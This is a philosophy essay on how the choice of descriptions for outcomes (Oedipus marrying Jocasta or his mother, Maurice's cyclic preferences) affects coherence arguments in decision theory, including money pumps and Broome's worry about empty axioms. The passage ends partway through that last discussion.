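# Preferences Under Descriptions and the Force of Coherence Arguments

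## Oedipus, preferences under descriptions, and what coherence requires

Normative decision theory studies what an agent's preferences must be like for the agent to count as rational. The dominant account, expected utility theory, lets the agent want almost anything so long as its preferences fit together. Arguments that preferences ought to fit together in this way are called coherence arguments. They concern preferences between outcomes, so applying them to a particular agent requires first deciding which outcomes the agent is comparing. This is usually easy, but it is hard when the agent thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is the same thing.

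### The case

In the Greek legend, Oedipus marries Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes, without knowing that she is his mother. Suppose that before the wedding he prefers marrying Jocasta to staying single, and prefers staying single to marrying his mother. He would sincerely state both preferences. In symbols, J ≻ S and S ≻ M, where J is marrying Jocasta, S is staying single, M is marrying his mother, and ≻ means "is preferred to".

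On one reading of these preferences, the outcomes are presentations, that is, ways of thinking of a thing ("Jocasta", "my mother"). There are then three outcomes, and Oedipus ranks J first, S second and M last. This is an ordinary ranking and can be represented by the numbers 3, 2 and 1.

The other reading takes the outcomes to be referents, the things that the presentations pick out. Marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother are one marriage, so there are only two outcomes, that marriage (m) and staying single (S). Oedipus now has both m ≻ S and S ≻ m. Decision theorists usually define strict preference from the weaker relation "at least as preferred as", written ≽, so that X ≻ Y means that X ≽ Y and it is not the case that Y ≽ X. Under this definition, Oedipus's two preferences imply both that m ≽ S and that it is not the case that m ≽ S. Johan Gustafsson observes in *Money-Pump Arguments*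 that, given this definition, nobody can have such a pair of preferences. So a critic who insists on referents cannot simply call Oedipus's preferences irrational, but has to say either that he has no preference relation over referents or that he has two separate attitudes which clash and which the usual definition of preference cannot accommodate.

### Sense and reference

The distinction behind the two readings comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The standard example is the planet Venus, which was called "Hesperus" when seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" when seen before dawn. Anyone can know without looking that Hesperus is Hesperus, but it took astronomy to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributed only the thing it stands for to a sentence, it would be hard to see how the second statement could be more informative than the first. Frege concluded in 1892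 that a name has both a reference, which is the thing, and a sense, which is a way of representing it. Philosophers call this way of representing a thing a "mode of presentation", here shortened to "presentation".

Frege's distinction bears on rationality because a person can have conflicting attitudes about the same thing without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and that her colleague Clark Kent is not, unaware that they are the same man. If the two names made the same contribution to a report of her beliefs, she would believe a proposition and its negation, which would be irrational. Intuitively she is not irrational, so the names must contribute something besides the man they refer to. Philosophers call such situations, including Oedipus's, Frege cases.

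This argument uses Lois's rationality as a premise, so it would hardly persuade someone who doubts that Oedipus is rational. But the encyclopedia entry also gives an argument without that premise. Lois sincerely denies that Clark Kent is strong, so it is plausible that she does not believe he is. If a reporter of her beliefs may swap the names, the reporter must conclude from "Lois believes that Superman is strong" that she does believe Clark Kent is strong. The reporter, who knows all the facts, is then committed to a contradiction. So there is some reason to distinguish presentations even before deciding whether the person who has them is rational.

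### Opaque and transparent reports of desire

Swapping one name or description of a person for another normally doesn't make a true sentence false. Oedipus married Jocasta, and Jocasta is his mother, so Oedipus married his mother. But if we replace "married" with "wanted to marry", the conclusion looks false, or at least misleading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* explains, using Lois again, why Oedipus's ignorance doesn't account for this. Lois's ignorance explains why she doesn't draw the conclusion herself, but not why the inference goes wrong, because what she knows is not one of its premises.

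The usual diagnosis is that a report of desire can be opaque or transparent. In an opaque report, the speaker conveys how the agent thinks of the thing desired, so using another name for the same thing may make a true report false. In a transparent report, the speaker conveys only which thing the desire is about, so any name for it will do. "Oedipus wants to marry his mother" is false as an opaque report but true as a transparent one, because the woman he wants to marry is in fact his mother.

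The modern discussion starts with Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). In Quine's example, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also knows vaguely of a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach and believes is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. For Quine, an opaque report of belief relates Ralph to a whole proposition, while a transparent report relates Ralph, Ortcutt, and an attribute such as being a spy. In the transparent sense, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not. Quine denies that this makes Ralph's beliefs contradictory. They would be contradictory only if Ralph believed of Ortcutt the single attribute of being both a spy and not a spy, and Quine does not allow the two separate beliefs to imply that.

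Quine extends the treatment to wishing and striving, and it fits Oedipus well. Oedipus wants, of Jocasta, to marry her, and he also wants, of Jocasta, not to marry her. He does not want, of anyone, to both marry and not marry her. This helps locate the problem in the referent reading. Transparent reports of desire do not by themselves show that Oedipus is inconsistent. The contradiction appears when one also treats preference as only a relation between two referents, which leaves no way to record that he was thinking of the marriage differently each time.

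The philosopher Nathan Salmon argues that substitution only appears to fail. On a view like his, Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong, whatever she would say about it. Oedipus's case also differs from hers because "his mother", unlike the name "Clark Kent", is a description that mentions the very feature that repels him. One could hold that he objects to a kind of marriage rather than to marrying a particular woman, and that his marriage to Jocasta is of that kind whether he knows it or not.

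Whether preference is opaque depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* contrasts "want" with "need". A thirsty man who thinks H2O is a rat poison may want water and not want H2O, but he needs H2O regardless of what he thinks. Preference in decision theory looks more like wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists regard it as a kind of judgment that explains choices, and such a judgment depends on how the agent conceives of the options. This supports the presentation reading but does not settle the matter, since one may still think that a rational agent's judgments ought to track the options themselves.

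### The coherence axioms

Expected utility theory starts from an agent's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which are chances of getting one outcome or another. In what follows A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between A and B (A ≽ B and B ≽ A), and {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. There are four coherence axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
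- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what these conditions amount to. Given some technical assumptions about lotteries, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number called a utility to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility:

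EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale.

In real decisions, the agent's own degrees of belief take the place of the given probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mushroom that the agent believes to be a paddy straw with probability 0.8 and a death cap with probability 0.2. Suppose a good meal has utility 1, death has −100 and going hungry has −1. Eating the mushroom then has expected utility 0.8·1 + 0.2·(−100) = −19.2, while leaving it has −1, so it is sensible to go hungry.

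The same method can measure how much Oedipus minds staying single. Set u(J) = 1 and u(M) = 0, and suppose he is indifferent between staying single and a lottery with a 0.9 chance of marrying Jocasta and a 0.1 chance of marrying his mother. Then u(S) = 0.9. This measurement works if the outcomes are presentations, but if they are referents there is no gamble, because he marries the same woman either way.

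All four axioms are open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgments people make but does not require them to make any. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death for ten dollars. People accept such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a dropped bill, although the implication sounds absurd at first.

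### The money pump

The most famous argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with the goods it started with but less money. Donald Davidson and colleagues gave an early version in 1955.

Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences, with A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. In Schwarz's version, the agent starts with C. A trader offers B in exchange for C and a penny, and the agent accepts because it prefers B to C. The agent then pays another penny to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

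As it stands, the argument fails if the agent knows what offers are coming, as both Schwarz and Gustafsson point out. The agent can see that it would pay to swap A for C at the third offer, so accepting the second offer would leave it with C and three pence poorer. It would rather stop at B, so it pays one penny for B, which it prefers to C, and declines the later offers. Nobody has exploited it.

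The repair is to ask for the money at the start. This time the agent has A and knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. The trader first offers to go away for a penny, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B for free. If it refuses that too, the trader will offer to swap A for C, also for free. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. At the middle offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer it is choosing between A less a penny and B. It prefers A to B by more than a penny, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

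A money pump is meant to prove that an agent with certain preferences will pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it fully understands the decision problem and makes no mistakes. Any loss the agent cares about would do in place of money. The argument doesn't require that such traders exist, because Gustafsson assumes that preferences that would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. His reason is that being rational should not be a matter of luck. Someone who thinks rationality is whatever serves an agent well in the actual world can reject that assumption, and the argument then loses most of its force. Gustafsson also assumes that only the options still open should matter to a choice, which rules out an agent that resolves at the start to refuse every offer and keeps to it. On these and some further assumptions,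 he builds pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a pump against violations of continuity.

Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole problem, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. This requirement is important for Oedipus because he does not know that J and M are the same marriage. His ranking of J, S and M contains no cycle, and only that fact could create one.

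### Judging such an agent

To judge Oedipus, we first have to decide what his outcomes are, since J ≻ S ≻ M is either a consistent ranking or an impossible one depending on the answer. Only then can we check his preferences against the axioms. That check can be too easy to pass, because, as the philosopher John Broome pointed out, any pattern of choice satisfies transitivity if outcomes may be divided without limit. The next question is whether a trader could exploit him, which depends on whether he is still ignorant of who Jocasta is, is about to find out, or already knows. The last question is whether his goals will change, and in particular whether pressure to be coherent will lead an agent to care about the things themselves and not about its ways of thinking of them. Jerry Fodor took Oedipus's predicament to be an exception among agents who mostly get what they want.

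## Choosing what counts as an outcome

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the actions open to the agent, and the columns are states, the ways the world might be for all the agent knows. Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one state. The agent has a credence (a degree of belief) in each state and a utility for each outcome. In a 2017 blog post, the philosopher Anna Mahtani asks what these states and outcomes are. The usual answer is propositions, but then we need to know whether "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author" express one proposition or two, given that Orwell is Blair.

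We need a rule of individuation, which tells us when two descriptions count as one outcome. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, some of which distinguish outcomes much more finely than others, and we would analyze the Oedipus case differently under each.

### Referents

The coarsest rule takes outcomes to be the things themselves. Suppose Oedipus's table has two columns, one in which Jocasta is his mother and one in which she is not. If he marries her, the outcome is the same marriage m in both columns. If p is his credence that she is his mother, the expected utility of marrying her is

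p·u(m) + (1−p)·u(m) = u(m)

On the referent reading, what Oedipus should do does not depend on how likely he thinks it is that the queen is his mother, so even if he suspected the truth, he could not use his suspicion in deciding. That seems wrong, and it is a more practical objection to the reading than the clash between m ≻ S and S ≻ m.

### Possible worlds

A finer rule treats outcomes as sets of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. Two descriptions then count as one outcome if they are true in exactly the same worlds. "Oedipus marries the queen of Thebes" and "Oedipus marries his mother" are different outcomes under this rule, because the queen might have been a woman unrelated to him. Oedipus knows that he is about to marry the queen, but he doesn't know whether he is in a world where she is his mother.

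Oedipus is uncertain whether Jocasta is his mother. This is ordinary uncertainty, which expected utility theory can already handle. Suppose his credence that she is his mother is 0.01, marrying her has utility −1000 for him if she is and 100 if she is not, and staying single has utility 0.

| | Jocasta is not his mother (0.99) | Jocasta is his mother (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Marry Jocasta | 100 | −1000 |
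| Stay single | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of marrying Jocasta is 0.99·100 + 0.01·(−1000) = 89. Staying single has utility 0, so he should marry her. Knowingly marrying his mother would have utility −1000, so he still ranks marrying Jocasta above staying single and staying single above marrying his mother (J ≻ S ≻ M). But marrying Jocasta is now a gamble over two outcomes rather than an outcome in its own right.

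The same utilities in the table also give sensible answers to further questions. Oedipus should call off the wedding if his credence that she is his mother rises above 1/11, or about 9 percent, where 100·(1−p) equals 1000·p. If he becomes certain of it, marrying her has an expected utility of −1000, so he stays single. If a reliable oracle offered to tell him before the wedding, his expected utility would be 0.99·100 + 0.01·0 = 99 instead of 89, so the oracle's answer would be worth 10 units of utility to him.

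### Properties

In this table, Oedipus dislikes a property, incest, and does not know which acts would involve it, so he does not have conflicting attitudes to a woman. Similarly, we usually prefer one alternative to another because of properties we care about. As Schwarz puts it, someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea will have a reason, perhaps the taste or the caffeine.

Dietrich and List, who have worked the idea into a formal theory, trace it in economics to Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 work on consumer goods and in philosophy to Pettit's *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology* (1991). The idea suggests treating two options as the same outcome if they share all the properties the agent cares about. A later version of the theory, in Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), lets the properties that motivate an agent vary with the context of choice.

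The property rule is hard to place on a scale from coarse to fine. Unlike the referent rule, it separates an incestuous marriage from an innocent one. But it also merges outcomes that the referent rule keeps apart. If Jocasta had a twin with all the qualities Oedipus cares about, marrying the twin would count as the same outcome as marrying Jocasta. If he loved Jocasta, he might well object, and we could respond by adding "being Jocasta" to the list of properties. We would then need to know whether being Jocasta is the same property as being the person who goes by some other name.

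### Two names for one woman

Homer's name for Jocasta, Oedipus's mother, is Epicaste. Suppose Oedipus has met Jocasta in Thebes and heard travellers speak of Epicaste, and he thinks Jocasta and Epicaste are two different women. He would like to marry Jocasta but would rather stay single than marry Epicaste.

If he has heard that Epicaste is cruel, the method of the last table still works, because he is unsure whether the woman in front of him is cruel and can weigh that risk like any other. Many apparent conflicts between names are probably like this. But he may also want to divide his credence over whether Jocasta is Epicaste, and the possible-worlds rule makes this impossible. On the view that Saul Kripke made standard, a name stands for the same thing in every possible world in which it stands for anything. So if Jocasta is in fact Epicaste, "Jocasta is not Epicaste" is true in no possible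 world, and he can't give it any credence.

Even "Jocasta is his mother" may be more like this than it seems. Kripke also argued that a person could not have had different parents. If he is right, Jocasta is Oedipus's mother in every possible world that contains them both, and the first column of the table, read literally, is empty. The calculation still works if we read "Jocasta" as short for "the widowed queen of Thebes", since someone else could have been queen. So we can treat this case as ordinary uncertainty only if a description stands in for the name or the states are something other than possible worlds.

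### Chalmers on the objects of credence

In *Probability and Propositions*, David Chalmers argues for the second option. He argues against referentialism, the view that if A and B name the same thing, then someone who believes that A has a property believes the same proposition as someone who believes that B has it. He claims that this view gives wrong results when combined with the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Under that rule, an agent who gets evidence E should change its credence in a hypothesis H to p(H | E), the credence it previously had in H on the supposition that E.

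In the first case, the lawyer Utterson knows that Dr. Jekyll has a property P but not whether he has another property, Q. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, but nine in ten people with both P and Q do. So Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence conditional on Jekyll having Q is 0.9. He then meets Mr. Hyde and sees that Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, although Utterson has no evidence of this. If referentialism is true, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia to 0.9, but he is clearly in no position to do that.

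In the second case Bayesian reasoning works well, and it is the referentialist who has trouble saying why. In the 1980s someone signing as Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California. Chalmers supposes that the literary scholar Don Foster has narrowed the author down to Thomas Pynchon or the poet Tom Hawkins, with credence 0.5 in each. Foster then compares the texts and finds similarities that had probability 0.99 if the author was Hawkins and 0.01 if not. His credence that Tinasky is Hawkins should now be

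(0.99·0.5) / (0.99·0.5 + 0.01·0.5) = 0.99

If Tinasky is Hawkins, a referentialist has to say that "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". On that view, Foster was certain of the proposition before he read anything, so the evidence could not confirm it, even though his investigation looks like excellent detective work.

A referentialist might reply that Bayesian theory describes ideal reasoners, who are certain of every necessary truth, including every true identity. Chalmers answers that neither Utterson nor Foster has made any error of reasoning, and that knowing every true identity would require something close to omniscience. If "Fred" names the truth-value of any true sentence, then "Fred is the value true" is a necessary truth, even when the sentence itself is contingent. A reasoner who knew every true identity would therefore know everything, and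 would have no uncertainty for probabilities to represent.

One could also reply that Foster believes one proposition under two guises, or presentations, with a different credence under each. As Chalmers points out, this requires a separate probability function for each guise, and standard probability theory has no rules for how these functions should interact. Assigning credences to pairs of a guise and a proposition would be simpler, but it amounts to giving up referentialism about credence, because such pairs distinguish "Tinasky is Hawkins" from "Tinasky is Tinasky".

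Fitts objects that Chalmers mischaracterises referentialism. On Fitts's reading, Chalmers's argument works only if the objects of belief, the objects of credence and the inputs to the credence function are the same things. Chalmers allows that the issue is partly terminological, and that beliefs might have more than one kind of object. I think the objection matters more for the theory of belief than for judging Oedipus. We need something to put in the columns and cells to calculate an expected utility, and the two cases show that referents are too coarse for the columns, whatever the object of a belief turns out to be.

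### Scenarios

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers proposes instead that the objects of credence are sets of epistemically possible scenarios. These are roughly the ways the world might turn out to be that we can't rule out by reasoning alone. He usually models them as centered worlds, which are possible worlds with a person and a time marked as "me" and "now".

The marking is needed because one can know all the objective facts and still not know who one is. Chalmers imagines Zaphod Beeblebrox watching the whole universe on a screen. Zaphod sees himself and a perfect duplicate, names them Alpha and Beta, and has credence 0.5 that he is Alpha. No further objective fact would help him. Oedipus could be in a similar position, because "my mother" contains the word "my". He might know that Jocasta's lost son is alive and about to marry her without knowing that he is that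 son.

A scenario belongs to a claim if an agent who accepted a complete description of the scenario should then be certain of the claim. The description uses neutral vocabulary, with no ordinary names, and includes the agent's own place in the scenario. If Foster accepted such a description of the actual world, he could trace the letters back to the poet and would conclude that Tinasky is Hawkins. If he accepted a description in which the letters trace back to a novelist called Pynchon, he would conclude that Tinasky is not Hawkins. So "Tinasky is Hawkins" holds in only some scenarios, while "Tinasky is Tinasky" holds in all of them.

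The same goes for "Jocasta is Epicaste". The woman Oedipus met is the woman the travellers spoke of in some scenarios but not in others. Again, his table has two columns, even though only the names differ, and his preferences are a consistent response to uncertainty.

The drawbacks are that the descriptions are far too long for anyone to grasp, and that the approach assumes they contain enough information to settle the claims in question. Chalmers defends this assumption elsewhere but does not regard it as obvious.

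### Objects under designators

Chalmers's argument is about credence, and one could accept it while taking outcomes to be referents. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, addresses outcomes as well. In her opening example, Tom has a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is a writer. So credence claims, like many reports of desire, are opaque: they depend on the designator, the name or other expression that picks someone out. Her reasons concern betting and choice, omniscience, and the Bayesian rule for learning. She then argues that the states, outcomes and actions in a decision table are opaque too. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, gives an example involving preference. If I don't know that Alice is Ms Smith, I may prefer that Alice is happy without preferring that Ms Smith is happy.

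In *The objects of credence*, the book the precis summarises, Mahtani says credences are about objects under designators. If we treat outcomes the same way, marrying Jocasta and marrying his mother are two outcomes for Oedipus, as on the presentation reading. José Luis Bermúdez goes further and allows such outcomes to count as distinct even for someone who knows they are the same.

Someone who agrees with Nathan Salmon about belief might reject the starting point that credence is opaque. Mahtani considers several ways of extending Salmon's view to credence, and argues that each either implies that credence is opaque after all or runs into serious problems.

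I find this persuasive as an account of how Oedipus thinks, but it raises a problem, because a verdict may now depend on which designators we use. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, an earlier paper by Mahtani, gives an example. Penelope, a doctor, has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. She knows that one of them is Ms Smith, who has already arrived, and the other is Ms Jones, who is late. She doesn't know which is which, and gives each possibility credence 0.5. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. Penelope can give the full dose to whoever arrived first or split it equally between the two patients.

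| Expected well-being | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her two patients as Alice and Belinda, treating the first to arrive is better for both, but if she thinks of the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, it is better for one and worse for the other. Many welfare economists accept the ex ante Pareto principle, according to which we should prefer a policy that gives someone better prospects and nobody worse ones. As it stands, the principle doesn't settle whether she should prefer this policy. Mahtani proposes applying it only when a policy meets that condition under every suitable way of designating the people affected.

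Bovens argues that Mahtani's principle is too strict. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two patients gets the medicine, and splitting the dose would do almost nothing for either. The coin toss seems better for both. But we can call whoever wins "Ms Lucky" and whoever loses "Ms Unlucky", and the toss is not better for Ms Unlucky. So the principle does not imply that the toss is better. In her *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani agrees that her principle settles fewer cases than we might expect, but maintains that we cannot go back to the original principle because it is incoherent.

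### Two envelopes and diagonal propositions

The choice of designator can also mislead someone who is deciding only for themselves. In the two-envelope paradox, you hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Call the amount in yours M. The other envelope contains either 2M or M/2, apparently with equal probability, so switching has expected value 0.5·2M + 0.5·M/2 = 1.25M, and it seems you should switch. But if you call the amount in the other envelope N, then by the same reasoning it seems you should keep your own.

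Mahtani thinks the problem is the designator "M". You expect M to be smaller if you hold the lesser envelope than if you hold the greater one, so "M" does not have a fixed value for you across the columns. She requires that the agent expect an outcome, as the table designates it, to be worth the same in every state. This also rules out a table for Oedipus with "he marries Jocasta" in both columns, because that entry is worth 100 in one and −1000 in the other. We have to write "an innocent marriage" in one cell and "an incestuous marriage" in the other.

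In *Diagonal decision theory*, Fusco (2024) prefers to keep the ordinary words and change how we evaluate them. She uses Robert Stalnaker's idea that the truth of an utterance depends on the world in two ways, because the world determines both what the words refer to and whether the resulting claim is true. In the case of "Jocasta is Epicaste", the two names belong to one woman in world w₁ and to two women in world w₂.

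| | Judged at w₁ | Judged at w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| What the words say in w₁ | true | true |
| What the words say in w₂ | false | false |

Each row has the same truth value throughout, because the proposition the words express is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, evaluates at each world the proposition the words express there, so it is true at w₁ and false at w₂. Oedipus is unsure about this diagonal proposition. Fusco suggests that rational agents assign credence to diagonal propositions, learn them, and value them. With two envelopes containing x and 2x, this gives keeping and switching the same expected value, 0.5·x + 0.5·2x = 1.5x.

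She also uses it to answer some of Mahtani's worries about Chalmers. One is that if credences attach to scenarios, as he proposes, it becomes hard to tell when two people, or one person at two times, have credences in the same thing. Fusco thinks we should welcome this. A woman who is certain on Sunday that "today is not Tuesday" may wake from an experiment that hides the date from her and have credence 2/3 in the same sentence. If we treated both credences as being in the same thing, we would wrongly accuse her of irrationality.

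Mahtani replies that in many of these cases the ignorance is not about language. Tom knows that "George Orwell" refers to that famous author and that "Eric Blair" refers to that customer in the café, but he does not know that they are the same man. I think this is a fair objection to Fusco's account of Tom, but a weaker one in Oedipus's case. In the legend Oedipus believes that the queen of Corinth, who raised him, is his mother, so he is mistaken about who "my mother" refers to when he says it.

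### Sentences and programs

Under the finest rules, the agent's preferences are over language itself. In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2018) by Blume, Easley and Halpern, the agent chooses between simple computer programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a test such as "the broker recommends IBM" and a and b are actions. The agent starts without any states or outcomes, but Blume and colleagues prove that if its preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which it maximises expected utility. So in their theory, what counts as an outcome is a fact about the agent, just as its tastes are.

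Blume and colleagues apply their model to an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18 percent of people when the figures described how many patients survive, and by 44 percent when the same results were given as deaths. In the model, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and an agent need not connect them. If an agent does see the connection, it is part of the agent's "theory", their term for what the agent takes for granted. They prove that the agent must be indifferent between any two programs that its theory makes equivalent.

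Oedipus could follow either of two programs on his wedding day: "if the bride is Jocasta, go ahead; otherwise leave" and "if the bride is my mother, go ahead; otherwise leave". He may prefer the first as long as his theory does not connect the two tests. Once he takes it for granted that the bride is Jocasta if and only if she is his mother, he has to be indifferent between them. I like this feature of the model because it bases the demand for consistency on what Oedipus has worked out, not on what is true. The drawback is that agents may take different things for granted, so an agent whose theory connects very few tests can have almost any preferences between descriptions.

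List (2024), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, makes a related proposal for credences. He builds states out of "tenable" sets of sentences. On one reading, a set is tenable if the agent cannot currently show it to be inconsistent. Propositions are sets of these states, and ordinary probability theory applies to them. There can be a state in which Orwell is a writer and Blair is not, so Tom's credences are coherent. Mahtani welcomes the approach but asks what rationality would still require if an agent's whims could decide which sets are tenable.

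There is also evidence that wording affects what people choose even when the money at stake stays the same. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments that show this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. People cooperate at different rates depending on whether the experimenter calls the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". People are also more likely to turn down a share of money when this is labelled "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it is labelled "reducing the proposer's ...". Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists need utility functions that depend on language.

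These results are strong evidence against the view that people care only about money, but weaker evidence that people care about wording itself. In several of the experiments, the wording seems to have changed what people thought was morally right, and people might reasonably care whether an act is right. The results also don't show that responding to wording is rational.

### Matching states and outcomes

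Whichever rule we choose, we have to apply it to the states (the columns) as well as the outcomes (the cells), so that both are equally fine-grained. The referent table at the start broke this requirement by dividing states more finely than outcomes. It had a separate column for the possibility that Jocasta is Oedipus's mother but listed the same marriage in both cells, so his credence in that possibility made no difference.

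The opposite mistake is easier to miss. Suppose we distinguish marrying Jocasta from marrying Epicaste as outcomes but keep metaphysically possible worlds as our states. "Jocasta is Epicaste" is true in every such world, as is "Hesperus is Phosphorus", so it has probability 1 from the start. Now let Oedipus learn it. If E has probability 1, then for any hypothesis H

p(H | E) = p(H and E) / p(E) = p(H)

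None of his credences change, so none of his expected utilities do either. But he has just made the most important discovery of his life, and he may well call off the wedding. With these states, we can represent what happened only as a change in his tastes.

Mahtani describes two ways out. We can keep possible worlds as the states and change how sentences correspond to them, for example by replacing names with descriptions or by using Stalnaker's or Chalmers's accounts. Or we can use states that are not possible worlds, as List does. She thinks all the versions she has examined face difficulties.

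Two columns are enough for the original case, one in which the woman Oedipus is about to marry gave birth to him and one in which she did not, as long as the cells also record whether the marriage is incestuous. We need the more elaborate method when the agent has only two names for something and no property to tell them apart.

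## Checking the axioms, and Broome's problem of empty axioms

If we treat presentations as outcomes, Oedipus ranks marrying Jocasta above staying single, and staying single above marrying his mother (J ≻ S ≻ M). The coherence axioms cover lotteries as well as outcomes, so we can't tell from this ranking alone whether he satisfies them. But if he has the utilities from the earlier example, u(J) = 1, u(S) = 0.9 and u(M) = 0, and ranks every lottery over the three by its expected utility, it follows by arithmetic that his preferences satisfy all four axioms.

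- Completeness: every lottery has an expected utility, and of any two numbers one is at least as large as the other. He can also compare J with M directly. If someone asked whether he would rather marry Jocasta or his mother, he would say Jocasta.
- Transitivity: "at least as large as" is a transitive relation between numbers. In his ranking, J ≻ S and S ≻ M require J ≻ M, which is the answer he just gave.
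- Continuity: there has to be a mixture of J and M that he values exactly as much as S. The earlier example supplied one, a 0.9 chance of J and a 0.1 chance of M.
- Independence: if u(A) ≥ u(B), then p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(C) ≥ p·u(B) + (1−p)·u(C), whatever C is. He prefers J to S, for example, so he also prefers an even chance of J or M (0.5) to an even chance of S or M (0.45).

A man who states J ≻ S ≻ M may still make a mistake about some complicated lottery, as anyone may. But he does not violate any axiom by not knowing who Jocasta is.

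One could object that J is not a proper outcome, because *Money-Pump Arguments* requires a final outcome to capture everything the agent cares about, and J leaves open whether the marriage is incestuous. But the arithmetic is the same if we use the outcomes from the earlier table (an innocent marriage, staying single and an incestuous marriage), and he passes again.

Passing means little, though, if nobody could fail.

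### Maurice's choices

John Broome raised this worry in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in the chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in Broome's sense, believes that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean also believes that some sets of preferences are irrational together. She accepts that preferences about means should follow preferences about ends, and that preferences should meet consistency constraints such as transitivity. If the consistency constraints exclude nothing, she differs very little from the extreme Humean.

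Broome's example is a man called Maurice, whose story Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells. Offered a choice between home and Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between home and mountaineering he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured, in his view, and not cowardly.) His preferences form a cycle:

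home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

They violate transitivity, but his reasons for them are not silly. The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case, in which a guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the host offers the two apples.

The usual repair is to say that Maurice has four outcomes and not three. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one thing, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another. If we call them home-not-Rome and home-not-mountains, his preferences become

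home-not-Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home-not-mountains

and the cycle has gone. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's reaction to this manoeuvre: "Where will it all end?"

The trouble is that the repair works just as well for people with no good reasons at all. Filipović's example is Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are two outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. In general, anyone with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A can split A in the same way and report

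A-not-B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A-not-C

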